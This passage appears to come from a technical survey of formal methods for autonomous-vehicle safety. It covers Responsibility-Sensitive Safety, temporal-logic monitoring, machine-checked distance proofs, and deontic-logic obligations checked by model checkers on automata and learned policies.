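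Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that no collisions occur if all road users respond properly, a stronger claim they call "utopia". The guarantee in *Vision Zero* (2019), which adapts RSS to braking assistants for human drivers, depends on the same condition. That condition does not hold on current roads. In Maierhofer and colleagues' recordings, about 37% of drivers failed to keep even the study's much shorter minimum safe distance.

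The claim that an RSS car never causes an accident depends on how Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define responsibility. They hold a road user responsible for an accident if he or she did not respond properly, so a car that always responds properly is never responsible, even if a court might disagree. In their example, a pedestrian waits at a red light beside a zebra crossing. The approaching car may drive at normal speed, and it is not responsible if the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop. That seems right for an adult, but most people would expect a careful driver to slow down for a small child at the kerb, and the duty of care was supposed to capture such expectations.

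Hidden objects cause another difficulty. Suppose a car follows a second car at a safe distance, and the second car swerves at the last moment around a third that has stopped. The first car can't swerve because there is traffic beside it, so it hits the stopped car. The first car isn't responsible, because it was entitled to assume that the second was keeping a safe distance from whatever was ahead. The second car behaved improperly but wasn't part of the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that no one is clearly responsible for this accident. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, who rewrote some of the rules in a deontic logic, found that RSS also lets a car facilitate an accident, as the next section discusses.

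### Monitoring RSS with signal temporal logic

In *Encoding and monitoring responsibility sensitive safety rules for automated vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019) wrote the RSS rules in STL, intending them for a wide range of uses, including standards, design, training and testing. Intel, Mobileye's parent company, partly funded the work.

The response time complicates the encoding because the car's duty changes once that time has passed. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020) separates a "hesitation" period during the response time from a "reaction" period after it. For the car in the example, the rule could be that whenever the gap becomes unsafe, acceleration stays at or below 2 metres per second squared for half a second and then at or below −4 until the gap is safe. If the car brakes at only 3 metres per second squared,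 its satisfaction margin is −1. This margin measures braking, so it doesn't show how close the cars came.

The 2020 paper applies these rules only to the car under test and restricts the surrounding traffic as little as possible. This approach finds more situations, but some of them are unfair, since no car can be safe if the one ahead may stop instantly.

In *Specification-Guided Critical Scenario Identification for Automated Driving*, Molin, Aguilar and colleagues (2023) state what the other driver must do. They tested a simple emergency-braking function in the CARLA driving simulator, with a lead car that braked abruptly. The function braked whenever the gap fell below a fixed threshold. A signal temporal logic monitor scored each run against the RSS distance rule, and an optimiser used the score to choose the next speed and threshold. In 70 runs, the optimiser found 11 violations, while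 a method that spread its tests evenly and ignored the scores found 2. As expected, the optimiser mostly tried higher speeds and lower thresholds.

Their formula is slightly stricter than RSS. It uses the response time to calculate the safe distance, but requires the car to be braking from the first instant the gap is too short.

In the agreement between the two cars, Molin and colleagues excuse a violation of RSS only if the other driver's breach falls within a set time of it. The more obvious formula, "if the lead car always keeps to its braking limit, then the rear car always obeys RSS", would excuse a rear car that tailgates in the first minute if the lead car brakes too hard in the tenth, because the "if" part is then false for the whole journey.

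### Checking the proof by machine

*Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) rebuilt the distance rules in KeYmaera X, the proof assistant that Ishii used for the Autoware controller. The model includes both the cars' continuous motion and the controller's choices. Each car may choose any acceleration within its limits when the gap is safe, and otherwise the rear car must brake. A proof about this model therefore covers every controller that follows these rules.

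The proof relies on a property that remains true after each control step: if the rear car brakes gently from then on and the front car brakes hard, the rear car will stop behind the front one. KeYmaera X could in principle have finished the remaining arithmetic automatically, but this would have taken too long, so Strauss and Mitsch split it into smaller steps by hand. They also proved the rule for two cars approaching each other in one lane, where both have to brake.

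Their other main result is that the distance is minimal. If one shortens the gap by any amount, however small, some permitted sequence of actions ends in a collision. The formula therefore contains no hidden reserve, and any safety margin has to come from cautious parameters. (The article prints the formula without the square of the response time in the acceleration term. This is presumably a misprint, because the safety theorem would be false for response times above one second. With a response time of two seconds and the acceleration used above, the printed version gives a gap three metres too short.)

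To get from the model to software, Strauss and Mitsch proved that a specific controller makes only choices the model allows, then translated it into Python using rules that preserve the proof. The translation treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact.

They also simulated a faulty controller that had no such proof. It continued to accelerate for one time step after it should have started to brake, and the rear car hit the one in front. A monitor derived from the model raised an alarm at that step, and braking then would still have prevented the collision.

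Strauss and Mitsch's machine-checked proofs cover the first rule but not the sideways rules, such as the one about cutting in, for which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a proof on paper. Strauss and Mitsch could treat forward and backward driving separately because a car has to stop before it can reverse, but it can drift left and then right without stopping. *A New Method for Mathematically Proving the Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles* (2022), from the National Institute of Informatics, announced Goal-Aware RSS, an extension of RSS that Ichiro Hasuo's team developed together with a formal logic for deriving such safety rules.

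### Slopes, ice and the choice of numbers

The proofs hold for any parameter values, but a car on a real road has particular brakes and tyres and drives on a particular surface. Koopman, Osyk and Weast raised this problem in 2019. According to Strauss and Mitsch, *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* uses Newtonian mechanics to analyse RSS on slopes and in varying road conditions.

Such conditions can greatly change the minimum gap in the worked example. On a 5% descent, gravity reduces each car's braking by about 0.5 m/s². The reduction matters more for the car that brakes less hard, so the minimum gap grows from 40 to about 47 metres. If the rear car reaches a patch of ice on which it can brake at only 2 m/s², while the front car stops on dry asphalt, the minimum rises to more than 95 metres. If neither car could brake at more than 2 m/s², the formula would require only about 20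 metres, because the front car couldn't stop suddenly either. It would be reckless to rely on this shorter gap, since the rear car has no information about the front car's grip. The difficulty arises when the surface differs between the two cars or changes while they brake.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that assuming the front car can brake very hard makes the rule safer but less usable. In the limit, the rear car must treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, which would require 65 metres in the example. The example's parameters may already be too cautious for highways. With both cars at 30 metres per second, they require 79 metres, although Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that ordinary highway drivers keep much less than 45. A self-driving car that commits to braking at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4 would need only 39 metres, but it would then have to brake sharply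 whenever another vehicle came too close, with human drivers behind it.

They propose that regulators set reasonable parameter values, with different ones for robots and humans and for wet, icy or snowy roads. This is sensible, but it makes the choice of values depend on perception, because the car has to recognise ice before it can apply the right ones.

The industry has since taken a step towards shared values with IEEE 2846-2022, which Molin and colleagues describe as a standard that sets out the minimal assumptions about other road users for safety-related models of automated driving. They take from it the assumption that the lead car's deceleration stays below a maximum. A common list makes it harder for a developer to leave out an assumption without anyone noticing. It helps less with the objection about road conditions, because the most important number on ice is the car's own braking,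 which is not an assumption about other road users. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) also uses the distance formula to define danger in the test scenarios of an international standard.

### What RSS assumes about sensing

Every calculation so far assumes that the positions and speeds of the cars are known. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish functional safety, which concerns hardware failures and software bugs, from nominal safety, which concerns whether the car makes safe decisions when everything works. RSS is a theory of nominal safety. When they design a driving policy, they assume at first that the car perceives its surroundings accurately, and they leave inaccuracies for later.

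Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate the probability of sensing errors rather than trying to prove that none will occur. Their design has at least two separate subsystems that can each detect any object, for example one using cameras and another using radar and LiDAR. If each subsystem made a dangerous error about once in 30,000 hours, and the errors were independent, both would fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. They therefore hope to validate sensing with roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving, whereas testing the whole car would take a billion. They also distinguish errors that threaten safety from those that make the ride less comfortable, so that the car doesn't have to measure everything equally well.

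The calculation depends on the two subsystems' errors being independent. Heavy fog can impair a camera and a LiDAR at the same time, and multiplying their error rates would then be wrong. Deliberate attacks are a greater problem, because someone who can deceive both subsystems at once can cause the one-in-a-billion failure at will.

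## Obligation, permission and agency in deontic logic

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) states what a car must and may do, but none of the formulas so far has a symbol for "must" or "may". The versions in signal temporal logic can detect violations, but they don't help answer questions about the rules themselves, such as what a car ought to do after breaking one, or whether the rules permit something their authors would reject. To answer such questions, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translated part of RSS into a deontic logic, a kind of logic philosophers developed for obligation, permission and prohibition.

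### Why "always" cannot mean "ought"

The operator for "always", written G in earlier sections and often □ by logicians, cannot express "ought" in a sentence like "the car ought to stay in its lane". In temporal logic □p implies p, because whatever is true at every moment from now on is true now. If □ meant "ought", every car would do whatever it ought to do, so no car could ever violate an obligation.

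The shortcut also fails after a violation. Suppose the car ought to stay in its lane but has left it. Written with the box, this becomes "p is true now and always, and p is false now", which is a contradiction. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so one could derive both that the car ought to return to its lane and that it ought to stay in the opposite one.

Both problems come from the temporal reading of the box. *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (Sulc, 2026) explains a deontic reading, on which □p is true if p holds in every *permitted* next situation. In the running example, a car at a red light can keep waiting, drive off once the light is green, or drive through on red. If the rules permit only the first two, then "the car does not move on red" holds in every permitted situation, so it is obligatory. It stays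 obligatory even if the car runs the light, because that situation is not permitted. On this reading, □p no longer implies p. Deontic logics usually keep the weaker principle that whatever is obligatory is also permitted, which holds as long as there is always at least one permitted next situation.

A box can therefore express obligation after all, but it leaves out the agent. The formula about the red light is equally true whether the car stops itself or a tow truck holds it in place. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also point out that standard deontic logic has many well-known paradoxes. They wanted a logic that could keep four statements about a lane change apart:

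- The car *will* change lanes. Perhaps it is about to hit a slippery patch, so this implies nothing about what the car does or should do.
- The car *can* change lanes. It may never use this ability.
- The car *sees to it that* it changes lanes. The lane change is its own doing.
- The car *ought to* change lanes. It may fail to, by choice or because it can't.

Dominance Act Utilitarianism (DAU), which the philosopher John Horty set out in his 2001 book *Agency and Deontic Logic*, can express all four.

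### A tree of possible futures

Suppose an automated car is behind a slow truck on a two-lane road, with another car coming the other way. The automated car can stay behind the truck or overtake it in the opposite lane. The oncoming driver can slow down or keep the same speed.

DAU represents this situation as a tree. Each branching point is a moment, and each path from the root into the indefinite future is a history. An action is the set of histories that remain possible after the agent takes it. If we ignore everything that happens later, four histories pass through the present moment, one for each combination of the car's and the oncoming driver's choices. "Overtake" is the set of two histories in which the automated car overtakes, because the car's choice doesn't determine what the oncoming driver does.

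In their 2020 paper, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas list three constraints on such choices:

- Every history through a moment belongs to exactly one of the agent's actions there.
- One agent's choice cannot remove another agent's options at the same moment, so every combination of choices is possible.
- Two histories that stay together until a later moment belong to the same action now. An agent can't choose today between futures that only part tomorrow.

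An agent sees to it that A if A is true in every history of the action it takes. Logicians write this as [α cstit: A], where α is the agent, "stit" abbreviates "sees to it that", and the c is for Brian Chellas, who introduced a similar operator. A drawback of this definition is that a car sliding on ice towards an unavoidable crash "sees to" the crash, because the crash happens in all its histories. The deliberative version, dstit, also requires that A is false in at least one history that was open at that moment, so it doesn't apply to the sliding car. The word "deliberative" is a little misleading, since the definition doesn't involve intentions.

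### From values to obligations

DAU derives obligations from values. Each history gets a number, and in the overtaking example the numbers might be these:

| | Oncoming driver slows | Oncoming driver keeps speed |
|---|---|---|
| Car stays behind the truck | 6 | 6 |
| Car overtakes | 4 | 0 |

One action dominates another if it turns out at least as well whatever the other agents do, and the reverse is not true. Staying is better in both columns, so it dominates overtaking. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it, and the car ought to ensure A, written ⊙[α cstit: A], if every optimal action guarantees A. Since staying is the only optimal action here, the car ought to stay behind the truck.

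It also ought to ensure everything else that staying guarantees. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the example of a limit on the motor's energy consumption, which becomes an obligation if it holds in every history of the best action, even if nobody considered energy when choosing the values. An obligation in DAU is a necessary condition of acting optimally, which is quite different from the ordinary meaning of "ought".

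If successful overtaking saves enough time to be worth 9 instead of 4, neither action dominates the other. Overtaking is better if the oncoming driver slows, and staying is better otherwise. Both actions are optimal, so the car is no longer obliged to stay, even if the outcome worth 0 is a head-on collision. Dominance ignores how likely the collision is.

Expected Act Utilitarianism, a later logic from the same researchers, corrects this by comparing actions by their expected value (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024, *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*). If the oncoming driver slows half the time, overtaking has an expected value of 4.5, so the car ought to stay. Overtaking is permissible only if the driver slows at least two thirds of the time.

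In DAU, A is permitted if the car has no obligation to ensure that A is false. This requires only that some optimal action leaves A possible, which is a weaker condition than the one Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give in their explanation, that the car can ensure A without violating any obligation. In the example, the automated car therefore has "permission" for the oncoming driver to slow down, even though it has no power to ensure this.

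DAU evaluates a conditional obligation using only the histories in which the condition holds. Given that the oncoming driver slows, only the left column counts, and with the revised value of 9 the car ought to overtake. By contrast, the ordinary implication "if the oncoming driver slows, the car ought to overtake" is false whenever the driver slows, because the obligation in it still depends on both columns.

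All of these duties depend on numbers that somebody has to choose. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas assume that all agents share the same values, which matches the RSS assumption that everyone follows the same rules but hardly describes real traffic. The numbers also mix the car's mission with its obligations, since 9 was the reward for saving time. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) put the mission into the reward and the norm into a separate logical constraint, then look for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy the constraint. This seems more sensible for a car, because a designer who raises the reward for punctuality would otherwise risk deleting a safety duty by accident.

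### Writing the RSS rules in DAU

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas deliberately leave out speeds and distances. They model the part of the software that decides to change lanes or turn right, and they treat a phrase such as "a reckless cut-in" as a single proposition that is true or false.

Take the rule against hitting the car ahead. If *crash* stands for such a collision, the direct encoding is

⊙[α cstit: ¬crash]

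This means that the car ought to see to it that there is no crash. The alternative is an obligation to refrain:

⊙[α cstit: ¬[α dstit: crash]]

An obligation to refrain from crashing requires the car to see to it that it doesn't deliberately bring about a crash, while a direct obligation requires it to see to it that no crash occurs. The two differ when a crash has become unavoidable. The direct obligation then lapses because no action can guarantee that there won't be a crash. The obligation to refrain stays in force, but the car satisfies it automatically, since nobody deliberately brings about what would happen anyway. The 2020 paper treated the direct obligation as an impossible demand that would remain in force, and the 2021 article corrected this.

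The choice matters more in ordinary driving, where most actions guarantee neither a crash nor its absence. Over a ten-minute drive, another driver could always do something unexpected. If no optimal action can rule out a crash, the direct formula is false, so the car has no obligation to avoid one. The refraining formula avoids this odd result but requires very little. A car that tailgates at 5 metres satisfies it, because a crash follows only if the car ahead brakes. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas suggest that a faster, lower-level controller could then prevent a collision. This works only if the car still has room to stop, so the refraining formula needs to be combined with something like the RSS distance formula.

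The rule about cut-ins is simpler. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write that the car ought to see to it that always, if a cut-in happens, it is not reckless. Since a reckless cut-in is a cut-in, the condition is redundant and the rule is equivalent to "the car ought never to cut in recklessly".

#### Right of way

The rule "Right of way is given, not taken" was harder to formalize. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first add that somebody must be given the right of way, because otherwise everyone waits forever. They assign this duty to the group of all cars, which ought to ensure that at least one car has the right of way. This group obligation fits a four-way stop, but it doesn't settle which driver should yield.

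No car may take the right of way, which means proceeding when some other car hasn't yielded. Under the first version of the formula, each car ought to see to it that either it doesn't proceed or every other car yields. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that if a car ought to see to it that A or B holds, and A has become impossible, it ought to see to it that B holds. So under this formula, a car that is sliding into a junction on a wet road and can't stop ought to make every other car yield. The car has no control over this, so they reject the formula.

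Under their replacement, the car ought to see to it that always, if it has not been granted the right of way, it doesn't proceed. The logical form is the same as before, although they describe this as a more passive attitude. "If not granted, don't proceed" is equivalent to "don't proceed, or be granted the right of way", so the theorem applies again, and the sliding car now ought to ensure that it is granted the right of way.

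In both versions, the unreasonable duty arises only if one insists that the prohibition still holds during the slide. In a model where the car can't influence the others, the prohibition would lapse, as the direct rule about rear-end collisions does. A designer who wants the prohibition to stay in force could use the refraining form, "the car ought not to deliberately take the right of way", which a car that can neither stop nor make others yield satisfies automatically.

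#### Assertive driving

The last encoded rule comes from a passage in which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject driving so cautious that it blocks traffic, and not from the original list of five rules. In 2020 Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote it as an obligation for a car trying to change lanes to refrain from waiting for a perfect gap. In 2021 they changed it to a permission, so the car may drive assertively but may also wait. This is an improvement, since few people would blame a driver for waiting. Temporal logic alone can't express this distinction between obligation and permission.

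However, the permission conflicts with the right-of-way rule, under which every optimal action keeps the car from proceeding before it has been granted the right of way. DAU therefore counts waiting as an obligation whenever the car could have done otherwise. The permission not to wait is then false, except in the marginal case where the car is granted the gap and moves into it in the same step. Counting a sufficiently large gap as granted right of way would probably remove the conflict, but the formulas would then need the distances that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas left out.

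#### The two missing rules

They also left out two of the five RSS rules as too vague to formalise: be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. The rules are vague as single sentences, and Hasuo describes all five as informal principles that become precise only for a particular driving scenario.

For avoidable accidents, however, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do give a precise version. It applies when a car is already dangerously close to another that has failed to respond properly. The car predicts that the other will keep accelerating or braking at its current rate, stopping if it is braking. If, on that prediction, the car can avoid a collision and end the danger within limits on acceleration and without violating its duties towards anyone else, it must do so. "If you can, you must" also combines ability with obligation, as DAU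 was chosen to do. The omission matters for the most striking claim that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas make about RSS.

### Does RSS let a car facilitate a crash?

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas claim that RSS lets an automated car facilitate an accident between two other vehicles. In their first example, the automated car brakes repeatedly, the driver behind it does the same, and a third driver runs into the second car. In their other example, the automated car suddenly crosses two lanes and startles a driver, who then hits another vehicle. Under RSS, each car works out its duties towards every other car separately, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas take this to mean that RSS does not cover accidents between other vehicles.

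The formal argument has four steps.

1. Let *crash* be an accident between two other cars that the automated car can facilitate. If the car deliberately sees to it that the crash happens, [α dstit: crash], it facilitates the crash.
2. The car refrains from facilitating it if it deliberately sees to it that step 1 is false.
3. RSS doesn't require the car to refrain, so the car may refrain from refraining.
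4. In Horty's logic, refraining from refraining is equivalent to doing. RSS therefore permits the car to facilitate the crash.

The equivalence in step 4 follows from the definitions. A car refrains from the crash only if one of its available actions would guarantee the crash and it takes an action that doesn't. To refrain from refraining, it must have had the opportunity to refrain and not used it. An action that guarantees the crash was therefore available, and the only way not to refrain was to take such an action.

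Step 1 is weaker because the dstit operator means that the car's action *guarantees* the crash, whereas braking repeatedly only makes one more likely. The people behind can keep their distance. Since one agent's choice can't remove another's options, a car can't guarantee a crash while the two other drivers can still prevent it. The dstit claim is therefore false for the braking car, and probably also for the one that crosses two lanes. Assuming that the car "can facilitate" the accident doesn't change what the operator means.

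The formula better fits the accident in which one car swerves around a stopped vehicle and the car behind hits the stopped vehicle, for which nobody is clearly responsible under RSS. If the car behind can't stop in time whatever its driver does, and the swerving car had an action that might have prevented the crash, then the swerving car deliberately brings about the crash in Horty's sense.

Step 3 also has a problem. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas cite two remarks in the RSS paper to support the position that the car may refrain from refraining. The first, Remark 1, only describes the car-by-car calculation, not which accidents a driver may ignore. The rule on avoidable accidents, which they didn't encode, covers accidents between other people if read literally, so a car would have to stop braking repeatedly if it could prevent such an accident by doing so.

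The precise version of that rule is much narrower and concerns only a car that is itself in a dangerous situation with another, so it wouldn't apply to a crash between two vehicles further back. The distance rules don't help either, since they let the car in front brake as hard as the assumed maximum at any time. German law covers this case by banning hard braking without a compelling reason. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore seem to be right that the RSS formulas leave a gap, even though their proof doesn't establish it for their own examples.

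Expected Act Utilitarianism could bring the proof closer to those examples, because it can express statements about probability, such as "the crash has a probability of at least 10%" instead of "the crash happens". A car that brakes repeatedly may well guarantee the statement about probability, and the equivalence between refraining from refraining and doing would still hold. Someone would have to justify the 10%, however. Makarova and Abbas reply to a similar worry that engineers often derive such thresholds from the failure rates of components and a study of what is acceptable. A crash between two strangers involves no component to test, so the threshold would have to come from a judgement about how much risk a driver may impose on others.

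### Obligations over time

Suppose the automated car overtakes the truck when it ought to have stayed behind. It is now in the opposite lane and will collide if it stays there, so every optimal action returns it to its own lane. In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's 2020 version of this example, the car then ought to return within two time steps. This new duty follows from the values at the new moment, and the earlier violation doesn't produce a contradiction. A designer using pure temporal logic would have to write a separate rule for this case, while one using DAU has to assign values to the histories, which may not be less work.

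Other duties should carry over from one moment to the next. If someone ought to visit a sick relative today or tomorrow and doesn't go today, they presumably ought to go tomorrow. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas looked for general patterns of this kind and found that plausible ones fail. For example, a car may have an obligation now to be in the exit lane at the next step, but no longer have that obligation when the next step comes. If it ignores the obligation and drives on, it may end up somewhere that makes the exit lane a bad choice. Similarly, a car that ought to leave the highway eventually, and still can, may lose the obligation because the only remaining way out is too dangerous to be optimal.

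Both counterexamples involve a car that acted badly. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add the assumption that the car acts optimally, and prove three patterns:

- If the car ought to ensure p at the next step, then at the next step it ought to ensure p.
- If the car ought to ensure that p happens eventually, and p can't be true yet, then at the next step it still ought to ensure that p happens eventually.
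- If the car ought to ensure "p now or q next" and its action rules out p, then at the next step it ought to ensure q.

These patterns are valid but less informative than they appear, because the inherited duty in each is already guaranteed to be met. In the exit lane example, the car has chosen an optimal action, and in every history of that action it is in the exit lane at the next step. All histories that pass through the next moment belong to this action, since histories that stay together until then can't belong to different actions. So when the car reaches that moment, it is in the exit lane whatever it does, and it can't violate its "obligation" to be there. In the other two patterns, the optimal action has likewise already guaranteed that p will happen eventually, or that q will happen next.

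Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove one further pattern that doesn't assume optimal action and that fits the example of the sick relative. If an agent ought to ensure "p now or q next", rules out p, and can still ensure q at the next step, then it ought to ensure q. The pattern holds only in models where, whenever the agent has ruled out p and can still ensure q, all its optimal actions at the next moment guarantee q. This condition is nearly the same as the conclusion. Designers who want missed duties to carry over can use it to set the values, but it doesn't show that those duties will carry over.

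An obligation in DAU concerns what a single action guarantees. Suppose a car ought to leave the highway at one of the next two exits, and either would be fine. Driving past the first exit doesn't guarantee that the car will take the second, because it could still choose not to. Only taking the first exit guarantees that the car leaves at one of the two, so DAU can't require the car to leave at one of them while letting it choose which.

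In their 2024 paper, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas address this with strategic obligations, an idea they also take from Horty. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at every moment, and it is optimal if all its actions are optimal. The agent has a strategic obligation to ensure A if every optimal strategy guarantees A. The strategies "take the first exit" and "pass the first exit, then take the second" both guarantee leaving. If these are the only optimal strategies, the car has a strategic obligation to leave and may choose the exit. Once it has passed the first exit, the only optimal strategy left is to take the second. It now has an inherited duty that it can still violate by driving on.

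## Verifying which obligations a controller has

Under Dominance Act Utilitarianism (DAU), a car's obligations follow from the values that its designers give to possible futures. These obligations are hard to foresee because even a small controller can have infinitely many futures. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore wrote a model checker, which they describe as the first for DAU. It takes a model of a controller and a formula stating an obligation, and determines whether the controller has that obligation.

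### From a weighted automaton to a verdict

The model is a weighted automaton, a finite set of states joined by transitions. For a car, the states might include "on the ramp", "on the highway" and "collision". Each transition has an action and a numerical weight that measures how good or bad that step is. The same action can lead to different states, since the car doesn't control everything that happens next. Following the transitions indefinitely from a given state produces the tree of histories that DAU requires.

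The designer also chooses how to combine the weights along a history into a single value, such as a discounted sum (in which later steps count for less) or the minimum. If each weight is the time to collision at that step, the minimum is the shortest time to collision in the history. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that with a discounted sum or a long-run average, the duties in a state do not depend on how the car got there. With the minimum, they might depend on it. Once the time to collision has dropped to half a second, every future in which it drops no lower has the same value, so the car might no longer have a duty to keep more distance.

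The checker works in four steps:

1. For each action available in the current state, build a copy of the automaton in which the car must start with that action.
2. Compute the best and the worst value of any history in that copy.
3. Drop every action whose best value is lower than the worst value of some other action.
4. For each action that remains, test whether the formula holds in every history that starts with it. The car has the obligation if the formula passes for all of them.

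The last step uses nuXmv, an existing model checker, and CTL*, a temporal logic that can also express whether something holds on every path or only on some path. Checking time grows roughly in proportion to the size of the automaton, but exponentially with the length of the formula. Conditional obligations take longer because the checker must first find the histories that satisfy the condition. If every state has three outgoing transitions and the condition covers ten steps, the checker may have to examine about 59,000 histories.

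### A car that ought to yield

Suppose a car at the end of a ramp can either yield to a vehicle in the nearest lane or not yield. If it yields, it waits for a short or a long time. If it doesn't, it either merges ahead of the other vehicle or collides with it.

| | Worst value | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 5 | 9 |
| Do not yield | −100 | 4 |

The best value of not yielding is lower than the worst value of yielding, so the checker drops "do not yield". Yielding is the only action left, so it is obligatory. The formula "no collision at the next step" holds in every history that starts with yielding, so the car is also obligated not to collide at the next step.

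A designer who wants a less cautious car might raise the value of a successful merge from 4 to 10. As in the overtaking example, neither action then dominates the other, so the checker keeps both. Since one of them can end in a collision, both obligations disappear. Lowering the value of a collision from −100 to −1,000,000 would not restore them, because the checker drops an action only if its *best* value is too low. To protect an obligation in DAU, a designer has to limit the value of the best outcome that violating it can produce.

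Under Expected Act Utilitarianism, which compares average values, the penalty matters again. If a successful merge is worth 10, not yielding has the higher expected value only when the chance of a collision is below about 5%. That threshold drops to about 1% if yielding is worth its full 9.

In DAU the duty disappears well before 10. Once a successful merge is worth 5, its value is no longer below the worst value of yielding, so the checker keeps both actions. Suppose the merge is worth 7, and yielding is worth 9 if the other driver is cooperative and 5 if the other driver is aggressive. Yielding is then better against either kind of driver (9 to 7, and 5 to −100), so the comparison used in the previous section would make it obligatory. The checker finds no obligation, however, because the ranges still overlap. Comparing whole ranges is correct when the model represents the other driver only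 as uncertainty, but it can miss duties when the other driver is a second agent who makes choices.

The ranges also include the effects of the car's own later choices. If a car that yields now could still make a bad choice and crash a minute later, the worst value of yielding might fall below 4, and the car would no longer have a duty to yield. Expected Act Utilitarianism avoids this by valuing each action as if the car will choose well afterwards.

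### Having a duty and meeting it

A result of "true" shows that the car has the obligation, not that it meets it. The checker examines what the optimal actions guarantee, regardless of which action the car's software picks. With the values in the table, a car whose software never yields still has the obligation and violates it at every busy ramp. If the merge value is raised to 10, even a car that always yields no longer has the obligation.

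Engineers could check whether a car meets an obligation without using any values. They could delete from the automaton every action the software does not choose, then check the formula "no collision at the next step" with an ordinary model checker, or they could use a runtime monitor.

The DAU check is more useful as a test of the designer's objective. A controller that always takes optimal actions meets all its obligations, so the designer of a value-maximising controller can use the check to find out which obligations it will meet under the chosen values. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas liken this to reward shaping, in which engineers adjust a learning system's rewards until it behaves as they want. However, many controllers don't maximise anything, so somebody has to invent weights for them before running the check, and the result then mostly reflects those weights.

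### Merging onto a highway

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried their checker on a controller that Alain Girault published in 2004 for cars joining and leaving an automated highway. If every car uses the controller, no collisions occur, and each car either completes its manoeuvre or safely abandons it. Their automaton also allows for cars without the controller. These cars may drive recklessly, so a collision is possible from every state except the one in which the controlled car has abandoned its attempt to enter.

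The model satisfies the first three missions checked: the car can eventually get onto the highway, it can reach the exit lane within four time steps, and it has at least one future in which it never collides. These are weak requirements because each requires only one suitable path, so a controller that crashed on most of its paths could also satisfy them.

The obligation never to collide fails in every state except the one where the car has given up, because no action by one car can guarantee that another won't hit it. Even the weaker obligation not to collide at the next step fails for the same reason.

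The car also has no obligation to ensure that it never collides *given that it never collides*, although such an obligation sounds trivially true. The condition only restricts which histories the logic compares when it looks for the best actions. For the obligation to hold, those actions would have to guarantee no collision in all their histories, including those in which another car hits this one. This result presumably comes from the definition and not from a run of the checker, because the published algorithm for conditional obligations accepts only conditions that can be settled in a fixed number of steps. "Never collides" is not such a condition. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas conclude that avoiding collisions is a task for the group of cars.

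A later version of the model implicitly includes a second car that normally avoids collisions, so a crash can happen only if the first car does not yield and the second drives aggressively. "Yield" has a high weight at first, and later tests use other weights that make "do not yield" optimal as well. The table shows the results at the entry to the highway.

| | Original model | Second car added | New weights |
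|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation not to collide next | No | Yes | No |
| Permission to refrain from waiting for right of way | Yes, trivially | No | Yes |
| Permission to make sure of not waiting | No | No | Yes |

The "trivial" permission in the second row shows that a positive result can be misleading. In the original model, the car always waits until it has right of way because it has no alternative, so it never deliberately waits in DAU's sense. It therefore has permission not to wait deliberately, but this permission doesn't let it merge any sooner.

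With the second car and the original weights, the car has the duty not to collide next but no permission to drive assertively. With the new weights, it gains both permissions and loses the duty. No choice of weights in this model could give it both the duty and permission to ensure it does not wait. That permission requires "do not yield" to be an optimal action, but the duty requires every optimal action to rule out a collision, which "do not yield" does not do. To separate assertive from dangerous driving, the model would need a third action, such as merging only into a gap of a certain size.

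A similar conflict arises when the car is an ambulance that sometimes has to leave the highway early. The original model permits the car to exit at once. In the changed model, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas can make considerate cruising the only optimal action on the highway, which keeps the car there for at least one more step and removes that permission. A designer who adjusted the weights only to make the car more considerate would probably not notice the loss without checking the permission.

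### Obligations of learned policies

The merging model had few enough weights to adjust by hand. Reinforcement learning trains larger controllers by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Its usual model is a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to each possible next state with a specified probability. A policy specifies which action to take in each state.

In their 2024 paper, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas check strategic obligations, which depend on a whole policy instead of a single action. Their checker computes the policy with the highest expected reward and deletes every action this policy doesn't take. It then passes the result to Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems, which tests a formula such as "the probability of never entering the playground is at least 75%".

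The method was tested on a model of a cart that has to balance a pole. The model has 50,000 states and more than three million transitions, so it is far larger than the merging automaton, but it is still a standard exercise and not a model of a car. Each obligation with a reported time took between 21 and 25 seconds to check.

The checker may report an obligation that the agent doesn't have. The definition requires every best policy to guarantee the formula, but when several policies are tied for best, the checker examines only one of them. The checker also computes its own best policy for the model, so the result doesn't show whether a trained neural network, which may have learned a worse policy, meets the obligation.

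#### Changing a policy to satisfy a norm

The paper's other example is a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high winds. It moves in the chosen direction 70% of the time and slips in another direction the rest of the time. Reaching the hospital adds 10 points, and every other square subtracts 1. The policy with the highest reward takes the shortest route, which almost always leads over a playground. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wanted the drone to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 75%.

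They adjusted the policy in small steps without changing the reward function. Whenever the probability of avoiding the playground was below 75%, they changed the policy in the direction that raised that probability most. Otherwise, they moved in the direction that raised the expected reward. The reward fell from 142 to almost 120, and the probability ended up oscillating around 75%. With a simpler method, which averaged the two directions at every step, the drone almost always avoided the playground, but the reward fell below 110.

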